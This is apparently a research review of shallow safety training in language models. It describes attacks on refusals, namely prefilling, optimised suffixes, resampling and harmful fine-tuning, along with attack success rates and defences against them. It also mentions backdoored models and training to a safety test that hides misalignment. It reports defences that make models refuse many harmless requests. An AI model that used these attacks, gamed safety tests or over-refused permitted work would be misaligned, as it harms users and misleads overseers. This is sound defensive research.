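# Whether shallow safety training is a liability or an asset for AI alignment

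## What shallow safety training is, and the two arguments about it

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests and to behave acceptably in general. Since about 2023, researchers using different methods have found that this training often changes a model very little. The change may affect only the first words of an answer, involve only a few of the model's internal components, or fit in a file a tiny fraction of the model's size. Researchers call such training shallow, usually as a criticism, because a small change should be easy to undo. Others have begun to see the small size of the change as useful, because it makes the change easier to produce and leaves less to check.

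### From base model to assistant

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Pretraining, the long first stage, uses an enormous body of text and aims only to raise the probability of the token that did come next. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, express this as minimising the average of −log p(next token | text so far). Many developers end pretraining with midtraining, a last stretch on a smaller and more selected body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text and does little else. Given a question, it may answer or carry on with a list of similar questions, since both patterns occur on the web.

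Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects prompts paired with good answers and trains the model to predict the answers, as in pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes it more likely to produce the ones that human raters or another model score highly. Safety training usually happens in both steps. The example answers include refusals, and refusing a harmful request earns a good score.

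Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, by its developer or by someone else. A company might fine-tune a model on its customer-service records (benign fine-tuning), or someone might train it on harmful requests with compliant answers to undo its safety behaviour (harmful fine-tuning). Either kind can change all of the model's parameters, the billions of numbers set during training, or keep them frozen and train a small add-on called an adapter.

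LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a common kind of adapter. It replaces a weight matrix W with W + γAB, where A is a tall, thin matrix, B is a short, wide one, and γ is a scaling factor (Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *NeST*). Training changes only A and B. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If A has eight columns and B has eight rows, together they hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many.

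The model has a hidden state for each token at each layer, which is a vector, often of several thousand numbers. In each layer, attention heads first add information from earlier tokens to this vector. A feed-forward network, whose units are called neurons, then adds the result of processing each position separately. Because layers only add to the hidden states, researchers can also change the model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector, called a steering vector. A refusal direction is the direction in the space of hidden states that separates requests the model refuses from requests it answers.

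The usual measure of safety is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer under a given attack. Papers count harmful answers in different ways. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave a model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 judge the answers. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, report one rate for answers that lack a stock refusal such as "I'm sorry" and another for answers that a judge model classifies as compliant. Rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare, and the change in the rate within one experiment is usually more informative than the rate itself.

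### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The idea that post-training adds little predates the debate about safety training. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA* that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment training teaches it which style and format to use with people. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis and inferred from it that a fairly small set of examples should be enough to make an assistant.

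They tested it by fine-tuning a base model of 65 billion parameters on 1,000 examples. Human judges rated the model's answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. Only thirteen of the 1,000 examples dealt with toxic or malevolent requests. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent, and it did worse when that intent was implicit.

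Later research has challenged the hypothesis. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) found that performance keeps rising with the number of fine-tuning examples, following a power law. A handful of examples was enough to set the style of a model's mathematical answers, but not to get the best reasoning from it. The paper called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification".

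Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, reply that the dispute comes from loose wording. They propose to measure the length, in bits, of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on a task when the program can use the model. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the open model Olmo3-32B's score on school mathematics problems from below 30% to 72.2%. Gaining the last few points may take a far longer program, which is how they reconcile their view with that of the critics.

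Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured mathematics, translation and instruction following, but not safety. The closest evidence on safety comes from *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025), which adapted only the final step that turns hidden states into token probabilities. This reproduced the safety of an aligned model but left a gap on mathematics and truthful question answering. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason to limit "superficial" to that step, which is a fair objection. Still, the difference between tasks suggests that refusing is among the more superficial things post-training teaches.

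### Four senses of "shallow"

Li and colleagues, who favour moving safety work into pretraining, argue that alignment through post-training is "fundamentally shallow". They cite findings that ten harmful examples can undo it, that it acts mainly on the first few tokens, that it needs only a small fraction of neurons, that a single direction can carry it, and that models drift back toward their pretraining. But these findings concern different properties, and "shallow" is used for at least four.

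Token depth is how far into an answer safety training still changes what the model is likely to write. A model is shallow in this sense if it reliably answers a harmful request with "I cannot" but complies when someone else supplies the first few words of the answer. Qi and colleagues found this pattern in chat models.

Update size is the number of parameters, or bits, needed to store the change to the model. The two measures can give very different results for the same update. Full fine-tuning of the kind Zhou and colleagues used can alter all 65 billion parameters, so the update is as large as the model when measured in parameters. But anyone with the base model and the training recipe could rebuild the result from the 1,000 training examples, about 750,000 tokens of text, so the update is a few megabytes at most when measured in bits.

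Component concentration is how few neurons, attention heads or directions a behaviour depends on. If deleting one direction from the hidden states stops a model from refusing, refusal is concentrated, however much training went into it.

Dispositional depth is how far training changes a model's tendencies in situations unlike its training examples. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives an example on its Alignment Science Blog. Training models on cases resembling the company's own test for harmful behaviour by AI agents improved their scores on that test but not on separate automated audits.

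Safety training can be shallow in one sense without being shallow in another. Qi and colleagues used just 256 safety examples, mixed with ordinary ones, to extend a model's safety behaviour much deeper into its answers, though harmful fine-tuning could still break it. Post-training may adjust every weight in a model and still leave refusal dependent on a single direction in its activations. Narrow training can also have broad effects. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on a narrow task unexpectedly produced harmful behaviour elsewhere. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) rightly says that localised refusal components suggest that some refusal behaviour is modular, but do not show that safety as a whole is a filter added at the end.

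### The two arguments

The argument that shallow safety training is a liability runs as follows.

1. Safety training changes a model only a little.
2. What little training installed, little training can remove.
3. The tendencies that the model acquired in pretraining remain.
4. So a model can pass its safety tests and still be a short step away from behaving as though nobody had trained it for safety.

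Qi and colleagues supply the best-known evidence for the second premise. They fine-tuned Meta's chat model Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples. After six gradient steps (updates to the model's parameters), the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9%. *NeuronGuard* (2026) extends the concern to component concentration. It treats a small set of safety-critical neurons as a single point of failure and trains the model to spread their safety role across more neurons.

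Ji and colleagues offer a theory of why safety training should be so easy to remove. They treat a model as a device that compresses its training data, and derive that when further training disturbs the model, its fit to each earlier dataset worsens in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. They compare this to pulling two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches more. Pretraining data outweighs alignment data by orders of magnitude, so the model loses its alignment first and moves back toward its pretraining behaviour. They call this elasticity, and in their experiments it grew with model size and the amount of pretraining data. The derivation assumes that the model is trained on all the datasets together and that the datasets are independent of one another. Real safety training comes last and builds on earlier training, so the theorem is better read as an explanation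 of the experiments than as a law about every safety method.

Li and colleagues themselves cite a counterexample to the general form of the second premise. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained hidden bad behaviours into models, and these survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Since some behaviours learned in post-training are hard to remove, refusals cannot be easy to remove simply because they were learned late.

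The third premise needs more support than it usually gets. The superficial alignment hypothesis concerns knowledge, capabilities and format. A model almost certainly still has the knowledge to describe a poison after safety training, but the claim that it also retains a tendency to offer the description needs separate evidence.

The opposing argument, that shallowness is an asset, starts from much the same picture of pretraining.

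1. A base model already contains most of what refusing a harmful request requires.
2. So a developer can install safe behaviour with a small change, cheaply, and install it again when needed.
3. A small change in a known place is easier to locate and inspect than one spread over billions of parameters.
4. A developer who can locate the change can verify or correct it without disturbing the rest of the model.
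5. So small, localised safety training is preferable where it works.

*SafeEvo* (2026) builds on the first premise. Its method finds a refusal circuit in the base model, before any alignment, and blocks training updates to neurons outside it. Behrouzi and colleagues make the case that safety is easy to install and restore. Training about 0.4 million parameters on average, they cut the average attack success rate on text models from 44.5% to 1.1%. When later fine-tuning had weakened a model's safety, they retrained the same groups of neurons and cut the rate from 53.8% to 0.8%. *ShallowDefend* (2026) is also on this side of the argument. It keeps the benefits of early intervention but no longer relies on a refusal prefix alone for the safety decision.

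The argument is weakest at its third premise. A small change can still be hard to understand, just as half a kilobyte of machine code is hard to read. Knowing which neurons changed is also far from knowing what the change does on untested inputs. The fourth premise is hard to reconcile with the narrow fine-tuning experiments, in which small changes did disturb the rest of the model.

Part of the disagreement is about who the attacker is. Behrouzi and colleagues assume that a company keeps the model on its own servers and that attackers can only send prompts. The fine-tuning attack of Qi and colleagues requires access to the weights or to a service that fine-tunes models for customers. Both results can hold, since a small update may protect a hosted model well but offer almost no protection once people can download the weights. However, keeping the weights private doesn't determine how the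 model tends to behave in situations its trainers never thought of.

### Three questions for each case

Which argument fits a given method depends on the answers to three questions.

We can measure how hard the behaviour is to remove by counting the examples, gradient steps or supplied words an attacker needs, but the count means little unless we also state what access the attacker has.

If people could directly inspect the change safety training makes to a model, that would be more useful now that models' written reasoning reveals less. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes methods that inspect a model's internals more urgent.

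A good score on a safety test can do harm if it hides misaligned behaviour outside the training examples. Anthropic calls training on cases close to its test risky because this makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it.

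## Refusals carried by the first few words, and training to recover from a bad start

Qi and colleagues used "shallow" to describe safety alignment that mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's response. They studied it in Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B. Both developers released the base model and a chat model made from it, so comparing the two shows what post-training changed.

### Where chat models differ from base models

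Chat models usually begin their refusals with the same few words. Given 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and the Gemma chat model opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. To find out how much safety depends on these openings, Qi and colleagues supplied the first words of the base models' answers.

Base Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions when it could answer freely. The rate dropped to 16.4% when the answer had to begin with "I cannot", and to 2.1% with "I apologize, but I cannot". The longer phrase lowered base Gemma-7B's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. These openings work because people who begin by declining in ordinary text seldom go on to do what they declined, and a base model learns that pattern in pretraining, so a developer who wants refusals only has to make the opening likely.

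This supports the view that a base model already has most of what it needs to refuse. It is weaker evidence about the base model's tendencies, since the same model complied with more than two thirds of the requests when it wrote its own opening words. The scoring was also lenient, because a GPT-4 judge rated each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5 and Qi and colleagues counted only the 5s as harmful. An answer that gave partly useful advice would therefore pass as safe.

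To find where in an answer the chat and base models differ, they measured the per-token Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. At a given position, let P(v) be the probability the chat model gives to v as the next token, and Q(v) the probability the base model gives it. The divergence is the sum of P(v) · log(P(v)/Q(v)) over every token v in the vocabulary, and it is zero when the two models make identical predictions. Suppose, with invented numbers and only two options, that the chat model starts a refusal with probability 0.99 and the base model with probability 0.10. The divergence is then about 2.2. If, further into a harmful answer, the chat model breaks off with probability 0.12 and the base model with probability 0.10, the divergence is about 0.002.

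The two models' predictions can only be compared on the same text, so Qi and colleagues had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo, which no longer refused, write a harmful answer to each of the 330 instructions. They compared the base and chat models' predictions token by token along each answer. The divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues found the same pattern in the newer Llama 3.1 8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 to about 0.5 within twenty tokens. Once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model continues it much as the base model would, although a divergence of 0.5 means their predictions still differ somewhat.

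### Why training stops after the first words

The calculation below uses invented numbers to show why ordinary safety training goes no deeper than the first few words. The probability of a complete harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest, given that token.

| | First harmful token | The rest, given that token | Whole harmful answer | Harmful answer if someone supplies the first token |
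|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| After ordinary safety training | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.0009 | 0.9 |
| After deeper training | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.01 |

Ordinary training makes the whole answer 500 times less likely without changing the second factor. Deeper training can then lower its probability by at most another 0.0009, which barely changes an average over the model's own answers. But when someone can supply the first token, deeper training cuts the chance of a harmful answer from 90% to 1%.

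The usual training data never exposes this gap. Qi and colleagues point out that people who write example answers don't write half of a harmful answer and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, so if a model nearly always opens with a refusal, training rarely penalises what would follow a harmful opening.

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, formalizes this as a theorem about reinforcement learning from human feedback. Let h_t be the expected harm of an answer given its first t tokens. The safety signal at position t equals the covariance between h_t and the gradient of the log-probability of the token chosen there. If every possible token at that position leads to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero and the model learns nothing about safety from that position. Young calls the point where harm is settled the harm horizon. Positions beyond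 it get no safety signal, no matter how long the training or how large the dataset. For the more realistic case where harm is only mostly settled, Young proves a softer bound on the signal, which shrinks with the square root of the variance in harm that the position accounts for.

Supervised fine-tuning needs a different explanation, because it trains on every token of an example refusal. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) point to a language model's tendency to continue whatever it has begun, which they call autoregressive consistency. Under the strict definition, the base model gives each actual next token after some position a probability above 1 − ε, where ε is small. Once a refusal has its first few words, the base model already predicts the rest well, so training on them changes little. The gradient of the loss with respect to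 a token's raw score is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gives that token. The gradient therefore has size 0.99 when p = 0.01, and 0.01 when p = 0.99. Lyu and colleagues show that the effect persists over many gradient steps, for supervised fine-tuning and for direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

The probabilities Lyu and colleagues measured are less extreme than the definition requires. In base Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5. At that level their bound places no useful limit on the gradient, so the theorem explains the direction of the effect better than its size. An average of 0.5 can still include many near-certain tokens, and they present the measurement only as support for a soft version of their assumption.

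Bach and colleagues place more emphasis on a token's position in the sequence. An early token is part of the context for every later prediction, so the parameters that influence it receive gradients from many terms of the loss, while a late token contributes only its own term. They call this gradient concentration. To test whether safety training had a useful effect at later positions, they lowered the scores of tokens that the base model favoured more than the chat model did, in proportion to the gap, at each step as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated text. This amplifies the changes made by post-training. With four harmful tokens already supplied, the attack success rate fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, and most capability scores changed by less than two points.

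That result seems to conflict with one of Young's predictions. Young expects chat and base models to differ somewhat late in an answer because a model uses the same parameters at every position, but only as a by-product of changes aimed at the opening, with no bearing on harm. If so, exaggerating the difference should not help. However, the experiment does not refute the prediction, because four tokens into an answer may still fall within the harm horizon. A better test would measure how often chat and base models break off a harmful answer at many depths.

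### How attacks use the opening

The most direct attack is to write the start of the model's answer, which researchers call prefilling. Llama-2-7B-Chat completed harmful answers in 42.1% of cases when given the first five tokens, and in 57.0% when given the first 40. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can do this. Some hosted models could be prefilled too. Qi and colleagues noted in 2024 that Anthropic let developers prefill Claude's answers to steer them.

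Other attacks get past the refusal opening indirectly. Some search automatically for a string of text that makes an agreeable opening more likely when added to a request. Others make repeated attempts. Qi and colleagues tested one that draws answers at dozens of randomness settings and keeps the most harmful. If each draw had a 2% chance of missing the refusal opening, at least one of fifty draws would miss it about 64% of the time.

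Bach and colleagues found two newer open models more vulnerable than an older one. With longer supplied openings, they got harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 90.1% of the time and from Qwen-3-8B 96.1% of the time, compared with 23.0% for the older Llama-2-7B-Chat. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that in models that write out their reasoning before answering, supplied openings usually hurt the safety of the reasoning more than that of the final answer, so checking only final answers would understate the effect.

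Fine-tuning exploits the same weak point. In the experiment on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four, and 87.9% after six. Qi and colleagues analyzed the process token by token and found that the gradients were by far the largest on the opening tokens. The chat model gives compliant openings to harmful requests a very low probability, so the loss on those tokens is very high. The first few steps therefore mostly change how the model begins its responses, where its safety behavior was concentrated.

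The same mechanism may explain why harmless fine-tuning also weakens safety. Chat models learn to begin ordinary answers with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the answers in many task datasets start with the content. That mismatch again produces large gradients on the first tokens, which may disturb refusal openings by accident. Fine-tuning on a dataset of database queries raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 13.6% in the first ten steps, but the rate was still only 14.9% after more than 600 steps. On a dialogue-summary dataset, the rate reached 22.1% after ten steps and 25.5% at the end. Qi and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis, but it fits the early rise in attack success well.

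### Training on recovery examples

One remedy is to train the model on situations that its training otherwise leaves out. Qi and colleagues assembled 256 triplets, each with a harmful instruction x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. Llama-2-7B-Chat wrote the refusals, and a jailbroken copy of it wrote the harmful answers. A recovery example presents the instruction and the first k tokens of the harmful answer, and trains the model to continue with the refusal. The harmful answer therefore breaks off in mid-sentence and the refusal follows without any transition. Human writers wouldn't produce such text and the model would hardly ever generate it, so it has to be made deliberately.

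The training objective has two parts:

minimise α · E[−log π(r | x, h≤k)] + (1 − α) · E[−log π(y′ | x′)]

Here π is the model's probability, h≤k is the first k tokens of the harmful answer, and E is an average over examples. The first part rewards refusing after a harmful start. In half of the cases k is 0, which gives an ordinary refusal, and in the other half it is a random number from 1 to 100. The second part uses harmless instructions x′ with the original model's answers y′ to preserve the model's everyday behaviour. Qi and colleagues set α to 0.2 and went through the 256 triplets ten times in batches of sixteen, or about 160 gradient steps.

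| Attack | Llama-2-7B-Chat | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful tokens supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 tokens supplied | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 tokens supplied | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised text added to the request (two test sets) | 36.5%, 65.6% | 18.4%, 19.0% |
| Resampling at many settings (two test sets) | 54.9%, 84.3% | 11.3%, 1.0% |

The per-token KL divergence from the base model also rose at later positions. Qi and colleagues point out that this alone would not show an improvement, because KL divergence measures how much two models differ, not whether the difference is for the better. The evidence of improvement comes from the attack results. These are most convincing for attacks that supply the opening of the response, which is the situation the training imitated. They are less convincing for attacks that use optimised text, which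 still succeeded nearly a fifth of the time.

The training did little harm to the model's general performance. On AlpacaEval, which has a judge model compare answers to everyday instructions with those of a reference model, the win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. Scores on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming rose or fell by at most 1.3 points. None of these benchmarks specifically tests whether the model has begun to refuse harmless requests because they sound dangerous, which is the side effect one would expect from more training on refusals.

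Bach and colleagues later retested recovery training on the same model, with their own versions of the attacks. It cut the success rate of supplied openings from 23.0% to 0.8%, and that of optimised text from 51.0% to 1.6%. Their more elaborate method reached 0.5% and 0.4%, but recovery training had left little to improve on this model. On newer models, more attacks still succeeded after their method was applied. The success rate fell from 90.1% to 14.8% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and from 85.9% to 44.3% on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct.

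Recovery training protected refusals well when fine-tuning weakened them by accident, but did little to stop someone from removing them deliberately. After fine-tuning on dialogue summaries, the attack success rate was 2.1% for the recovery-trained model and 23.4% for the original chat model. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the rates were 55.2% and 88.9%. When the harmful examples all contained a secret trigger phrase, the recovery-trained model gave harmful answers to 80.0% of requests with the phrase, compared with 90.9% for the original model.

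### Where greater depth falls short

Recovery examples prepare a model for an answer that starts badly. Lyu and colleagues tested what happens when the harmful text appears later, after the model has begun to refuse. They let a refusal run for a random number of tokens, inserted a short passage from a harmful answer, and had the model continue. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9b-it gave harmful answers more than 75% of the time. Even a long refusal gave little protection, because the models continued from the harmful passage that came last.

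An attacker generally needs to run the model to insert text in the middle of an answer, and someone who can run it can often fine-tune it as well. The practical threat is therefore limited, but the experiment is a good test of what a model learns from recovery training. Lyu and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat three kinds of further training and tested each version with harmful passages of 25 to 100 tokens. The table gives the attack success rates for the shortest and longest passages.

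| Further training | Passage inside a refusal (25 / 100 tokens) | Passage at the start (25 / 100 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 76.6% / 85.8% | 75.3% / 84.3% |
| Recovery from a harmful start | 18.4% / 34.3% | 3.8% / 20.9% |
| Recovery from the worst insertion | 2.7% / 5.9% | 6.5% / 21.2% |

The last row is their own method. For each training example, it tries inserting a passage at 32 places in the refusal, picks the place where the passage most favours a harmful continuation over a new refusal, and trains the model to recover from there.

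Lyu and colleagues conclude from these results that making alignment deeper is "helpful but incomplete", and that training should teach models to break off a harmful continuation wherever it begins. The results support that, although recovery training also did rather well against an attack absent from its training data. The comparison may also be a little unfair to recovery training, because Lyu and colleagues always used a harmful start of 50 tokens, while Qi and colleagues varied the length and mixed in ordinary refusals.

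Their own method has a similar limit. On Gemma-2-9b-it, when a 100-token harmful passage came at the start, attacks succeeded 29.2% of the time against the model trained on insertions and 22.6% of the time against the recovery-trained one. Each kind of training worked best in situations like its own examples. This suggests that the models learned to recover from particular kinds of trouble more than they learned a general tendency to stop doing harm, though tests with supplied text can't settle this.

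Deeper safety training also has a drawback, at least in theory. Young analyses an objective that penalises a model for failing to break off a harmful answer, and finds that past the harm horizon a penalty of strength β adds β to the log-odds of recovery. If the base model would break off at some point with probability 0.01, a penalty of 5 raises this to about 0.60. If the base probability is 0.0001, the same penalty raises it only to about 0.015. Recovery deep inside a fluent harmful answer may therefore require a very strong penalty, which pulls the model further from the base model and may make it somewhat less fluent or knowledgeable. Young adds that finishing an answer and putting it in context may sometimes do less harm than stopping halfway.

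Later methods try to address these weaknesses. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) keeps the recovery examples and adds a penalty that makes harmful content itself less likely, so safety no longer depends on the refusal alone. *Self-ReSET* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning works better for reasoning models than supervised training on prewritten recoveries, because the prewritten text differs too much from the model's own reasoning and the model's mistakes change during training. *Beyond Safe Data* starts earlier, by adding safety reflections to the pretraining text.

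### Guarding the first tokens instead

Qi and colleagues' other remedy takes the opposite approach. If safety depends on the first few tokens, a company that fine-tunes models for customers could let everything else change and hold those tokens nearly fixed. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises the sum of −log π(y_t) over the tokens y_t of the example answers. The constrained version minimises

the sum over t of −(2/β_t) · log σ(β_t · log[π(y_t) / π_aligned(y_t)])

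where π_aligned is the probability under the original chat model, σ is the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and β_t sets how tightly the constraint holds at position t. All the probabilities are conditional on the prompt and the preceding tokens.

The formula's gradient is the ordinary gradient at each token multiplied by a weight, 2σ(β_t · log[π_aligned(y_t) / π(y_t)]). At the start of fine-tuning, the two models are identical and the weight is 1. As fine-tuning makes a token more likely than it was under the original model, the weight falls and that token has less influence on further training. If a token has become ten times as likely, the weight is still about 0.89 with β_t = 0.1, but with β_t = 2 it is about 0.02 and learning at that position has nearly stopped. Qi and colleagues used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for the rest.

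After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat had an attack success rate of 4.6% with the constraint and 88.9% without it. For Gemma, the figures were 1.9% and 81.6%. The constraint also worked fairly well against training that taught the models to be absolutely obedient, with rates of 8.1% for Llama and 9.1% for Gemma, compared with about 80% or more for ordinary fine-tuning. Customers would still get most of the benefit of fine-tuning. The constrained Llama model scored within two points of ordinary fine-tuning on dialogue summaries and database queries, although it scored 37.4% on school mathematics, compared with 41.7%.

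It matters which tokens are tightly constrained. When Qi and colleagues applied the weak setting of 0.1 to every token, harmful fine-tuning succeeded 86.2% of the time. Applying the strong setting of 2 to every token cut this to 0.5%, but the model learned its new tasks less well. It scored 42.5% on dialogue summaries, compared with 50.1% under the uneven setting, and its score on school mathematics fell to 2.1%, from 25.5% before fine-tuning. A tight constraint is practical only because so few tokens need it. The experiment is therefore further evidence that safety is concentrated in the first few tokens, and an early example of using that fact. *ShallowDefend* later relied on a similar concentration in its defence for whole conversations.

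The method is somewhat sensitive to large early updates. Because every weight starts at 1, the first gradient step is the same as in ordinary fine-tuning, and a large one can do damage before the constraint takes effect. Qi and colleagues therefore raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. Without this precaution, the attack success rate was 29.1% instead of 4.6% after fine-tuning on harmful examples, and 69.6% instead of 8.1% after obedience training. Applying the constraint to the recovery-trained model gave little extra protection, as harmful examples still brought the rate to 5.2%.

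Above all, the constraint works only if whoever runs the training applies it. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can impose it on every customer, and Qi and colleagues recommend it for that purpose. But someone who has downloaded the weights can fine-tune the model without it.

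## Defences that make use of concentrated safety behaviour

Constraining the first tokens protects a model during fine-tuning. Two other methods use the same concentration of safety behaviour while the model is answering users. Any-Depth Alignment repeats the tokens that normally come just before a refusal, and ShallowDefend trains the model to write a safety decision before each reply.

A cruder approach is to make every answer begin with a refusal. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) tests this on Llama-3.1-8B. The model scored 99.0% on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, but it also refused 29% of the harmless requests in another test set, up from 10%. A fixed opening is the same whatever the user asks, so a better defence has to use the information the model has about the request.

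### Repeating the start of the assistant's turn

Chat software marks the end of the user's turn and the start of the assistant's with a group of tokens called the assistant header. In safety training, refusals come directly after this header. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Any-Depth Alignment* that this repeated pairing concentrates a model's safety response in the header. When they inserted the header again in the middle of a harmful answer, models often stopped and refused.

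They built two defences on this. The simpler one, which they call Rethinking, needs no training. At regular intervals, the software copies the unfinished answer, adds the header and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If those tokens contain a refusal, the answer stops and the user receives the refusal. Otherwise the software discards the copy and the answer continues.

The other defence generates no extra text. It uses a linear probe, a simple classifier that checks whether a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state passes a threshold. Zhang and colleagues trained the probe on about 600,000 hidden states, taken every 25 tokens from harmful and harmless answers. Applied to the hidden state at an inserted header token, it correctly classified more than 99.5% of new examples in every model family they tried. A probe applied to the last token of the answer itself did clearly worse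 on the same text. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds, however long the answer is.

To test the defences, they fine-tuned a GPT model to comply with harmful requests and had it write answers averaging more than 3,500 tokens. They then gave the beginnings of these answers to chat models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families, a DeepSeek reasoning model, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The table gives results for Gemma-2-9B with 500 harmful tokens supplied. XSTest contains harmless requests that sound dangerous.

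| Defence | Harmful answers stopped (range over four test sets) | Harmless XSTest requests refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0–1.3% | 14.0% |
| Recovery training | 47.0–61.3% | 12.8% |
| Asking the model whether its answer is harmful | 95.0–99.2% | 20.6% |
| Rethinking | 79.2–93.6% | 6.2% |
| Probe at the header | 99.7–100.0% | 0.4% |

The last column makes the new defences look slightly better than they are because, for the bottom three rows, it counts only the alarms that the defence itself raised. Gemma would still refuse 14.0% of these requests without the defence, so users of the probe-protected model would see wrong refusals between 14.0% and 14.4% of the time, which is still a very small increase. On seven ordinary benchmarks, the probe flagged at most 1.8% of Gemma's answers.

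Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after 100 harmful tokens. With Rethinking, it refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500.

Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals without removing the information that the probe relies on. Fifty steps of ordinary fine-tuning cut the recovery-trained Gemma model's refusal rate from 90% to 10% when 100 harmful tokens were supplied. The probe still caught more than 99% of harmful answers after 1,000 such steps, and about 90% after fine-tuning on harmful data.

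However, the probe may have learned partly to recognise one model's way of writing. The main text calls the tests out of distribution, but according to the paper's appendix, the harmful training texts came from the same jailbroken GPT model that wrote the test answers, while the harmless texts came from elsewhere. Attacks that use only prompts are a better test, because the attacked model then writes its own harmful text. On Gemma, the probe cut the average success rate of these attacks from over 50% to 2%. But Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if any check raised an alarm, even when the user had already received some of the harmful answer. Rethinking avoids the problem with the training data because it has no trained probe.

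### A written decision before each reply

An attacker can spread a harmful request over several turns so that no single message looks harmful. *ShallowDefend* addresses this by having the model write a short assessment of the user's intent at every turn, then a decision to comply or refuse, and then the reply. The model therefore has the decision in its context when it writes the reply.

A prompt is enough to produce this format, and reinforcement learning then improves the decisions. The researchers expanded requests they already knew to be harmful or harmless into training conversations. In one version of the training, the model earns a reward of 1 if its decision in the last turn is correct and a reply follows, and 0 otherwise, so no judge model has to rate the reply. If no reply were required, the model could earn full reward by writing only "REFUSE". Another version uses a judge and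 adds the option of steering the user toward something safe.

The table shows the results for the version without a judge. The first column averages five sets of multi-turn attacks, the second covers the one set that people wrote by hand, and the third shows refusals of harmless requests in a test called XSB.

| Model | Safe replies, average | Safe replies to human-written attacks | Harmless XSB requests refused |
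|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original chat model | 59.9% | 38.0% | 30.0% |
| with the prompt only | 66.3% | 44.3% | 33.8% |
| after training | 90.4% | 58.5% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, original chat model | 46.1% | 22.3% | 15.6% |
| with the prompt only | 71.8% | 46.9% | 37.9% |
| after training | 93.4% | 75.2% | 56.8% |

Both models trained in *ShallowDefend* refused more than half of the harmless requests in XSB, although their general capability scores barely changed. The paper describes the loss of helpfulness as modest, which seems to understate it.

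The researchers also measured the per-token divergence between the trained model and the same model with only the prompt. The divergence was spread over the positions where the assessment normally appears, peaked around the usual position of the decision, and then faded. They conclude that training moved the safety behaviour from the opening words to the assessment and decision. The measurement supports this only loosely, because all the models predicted the same text, the original chat model's ordinary reply, which contains neither an assessment nor a decision. The peak therefore shows how many tokens into a response the models differ most, but not how they differ at an actual decision.

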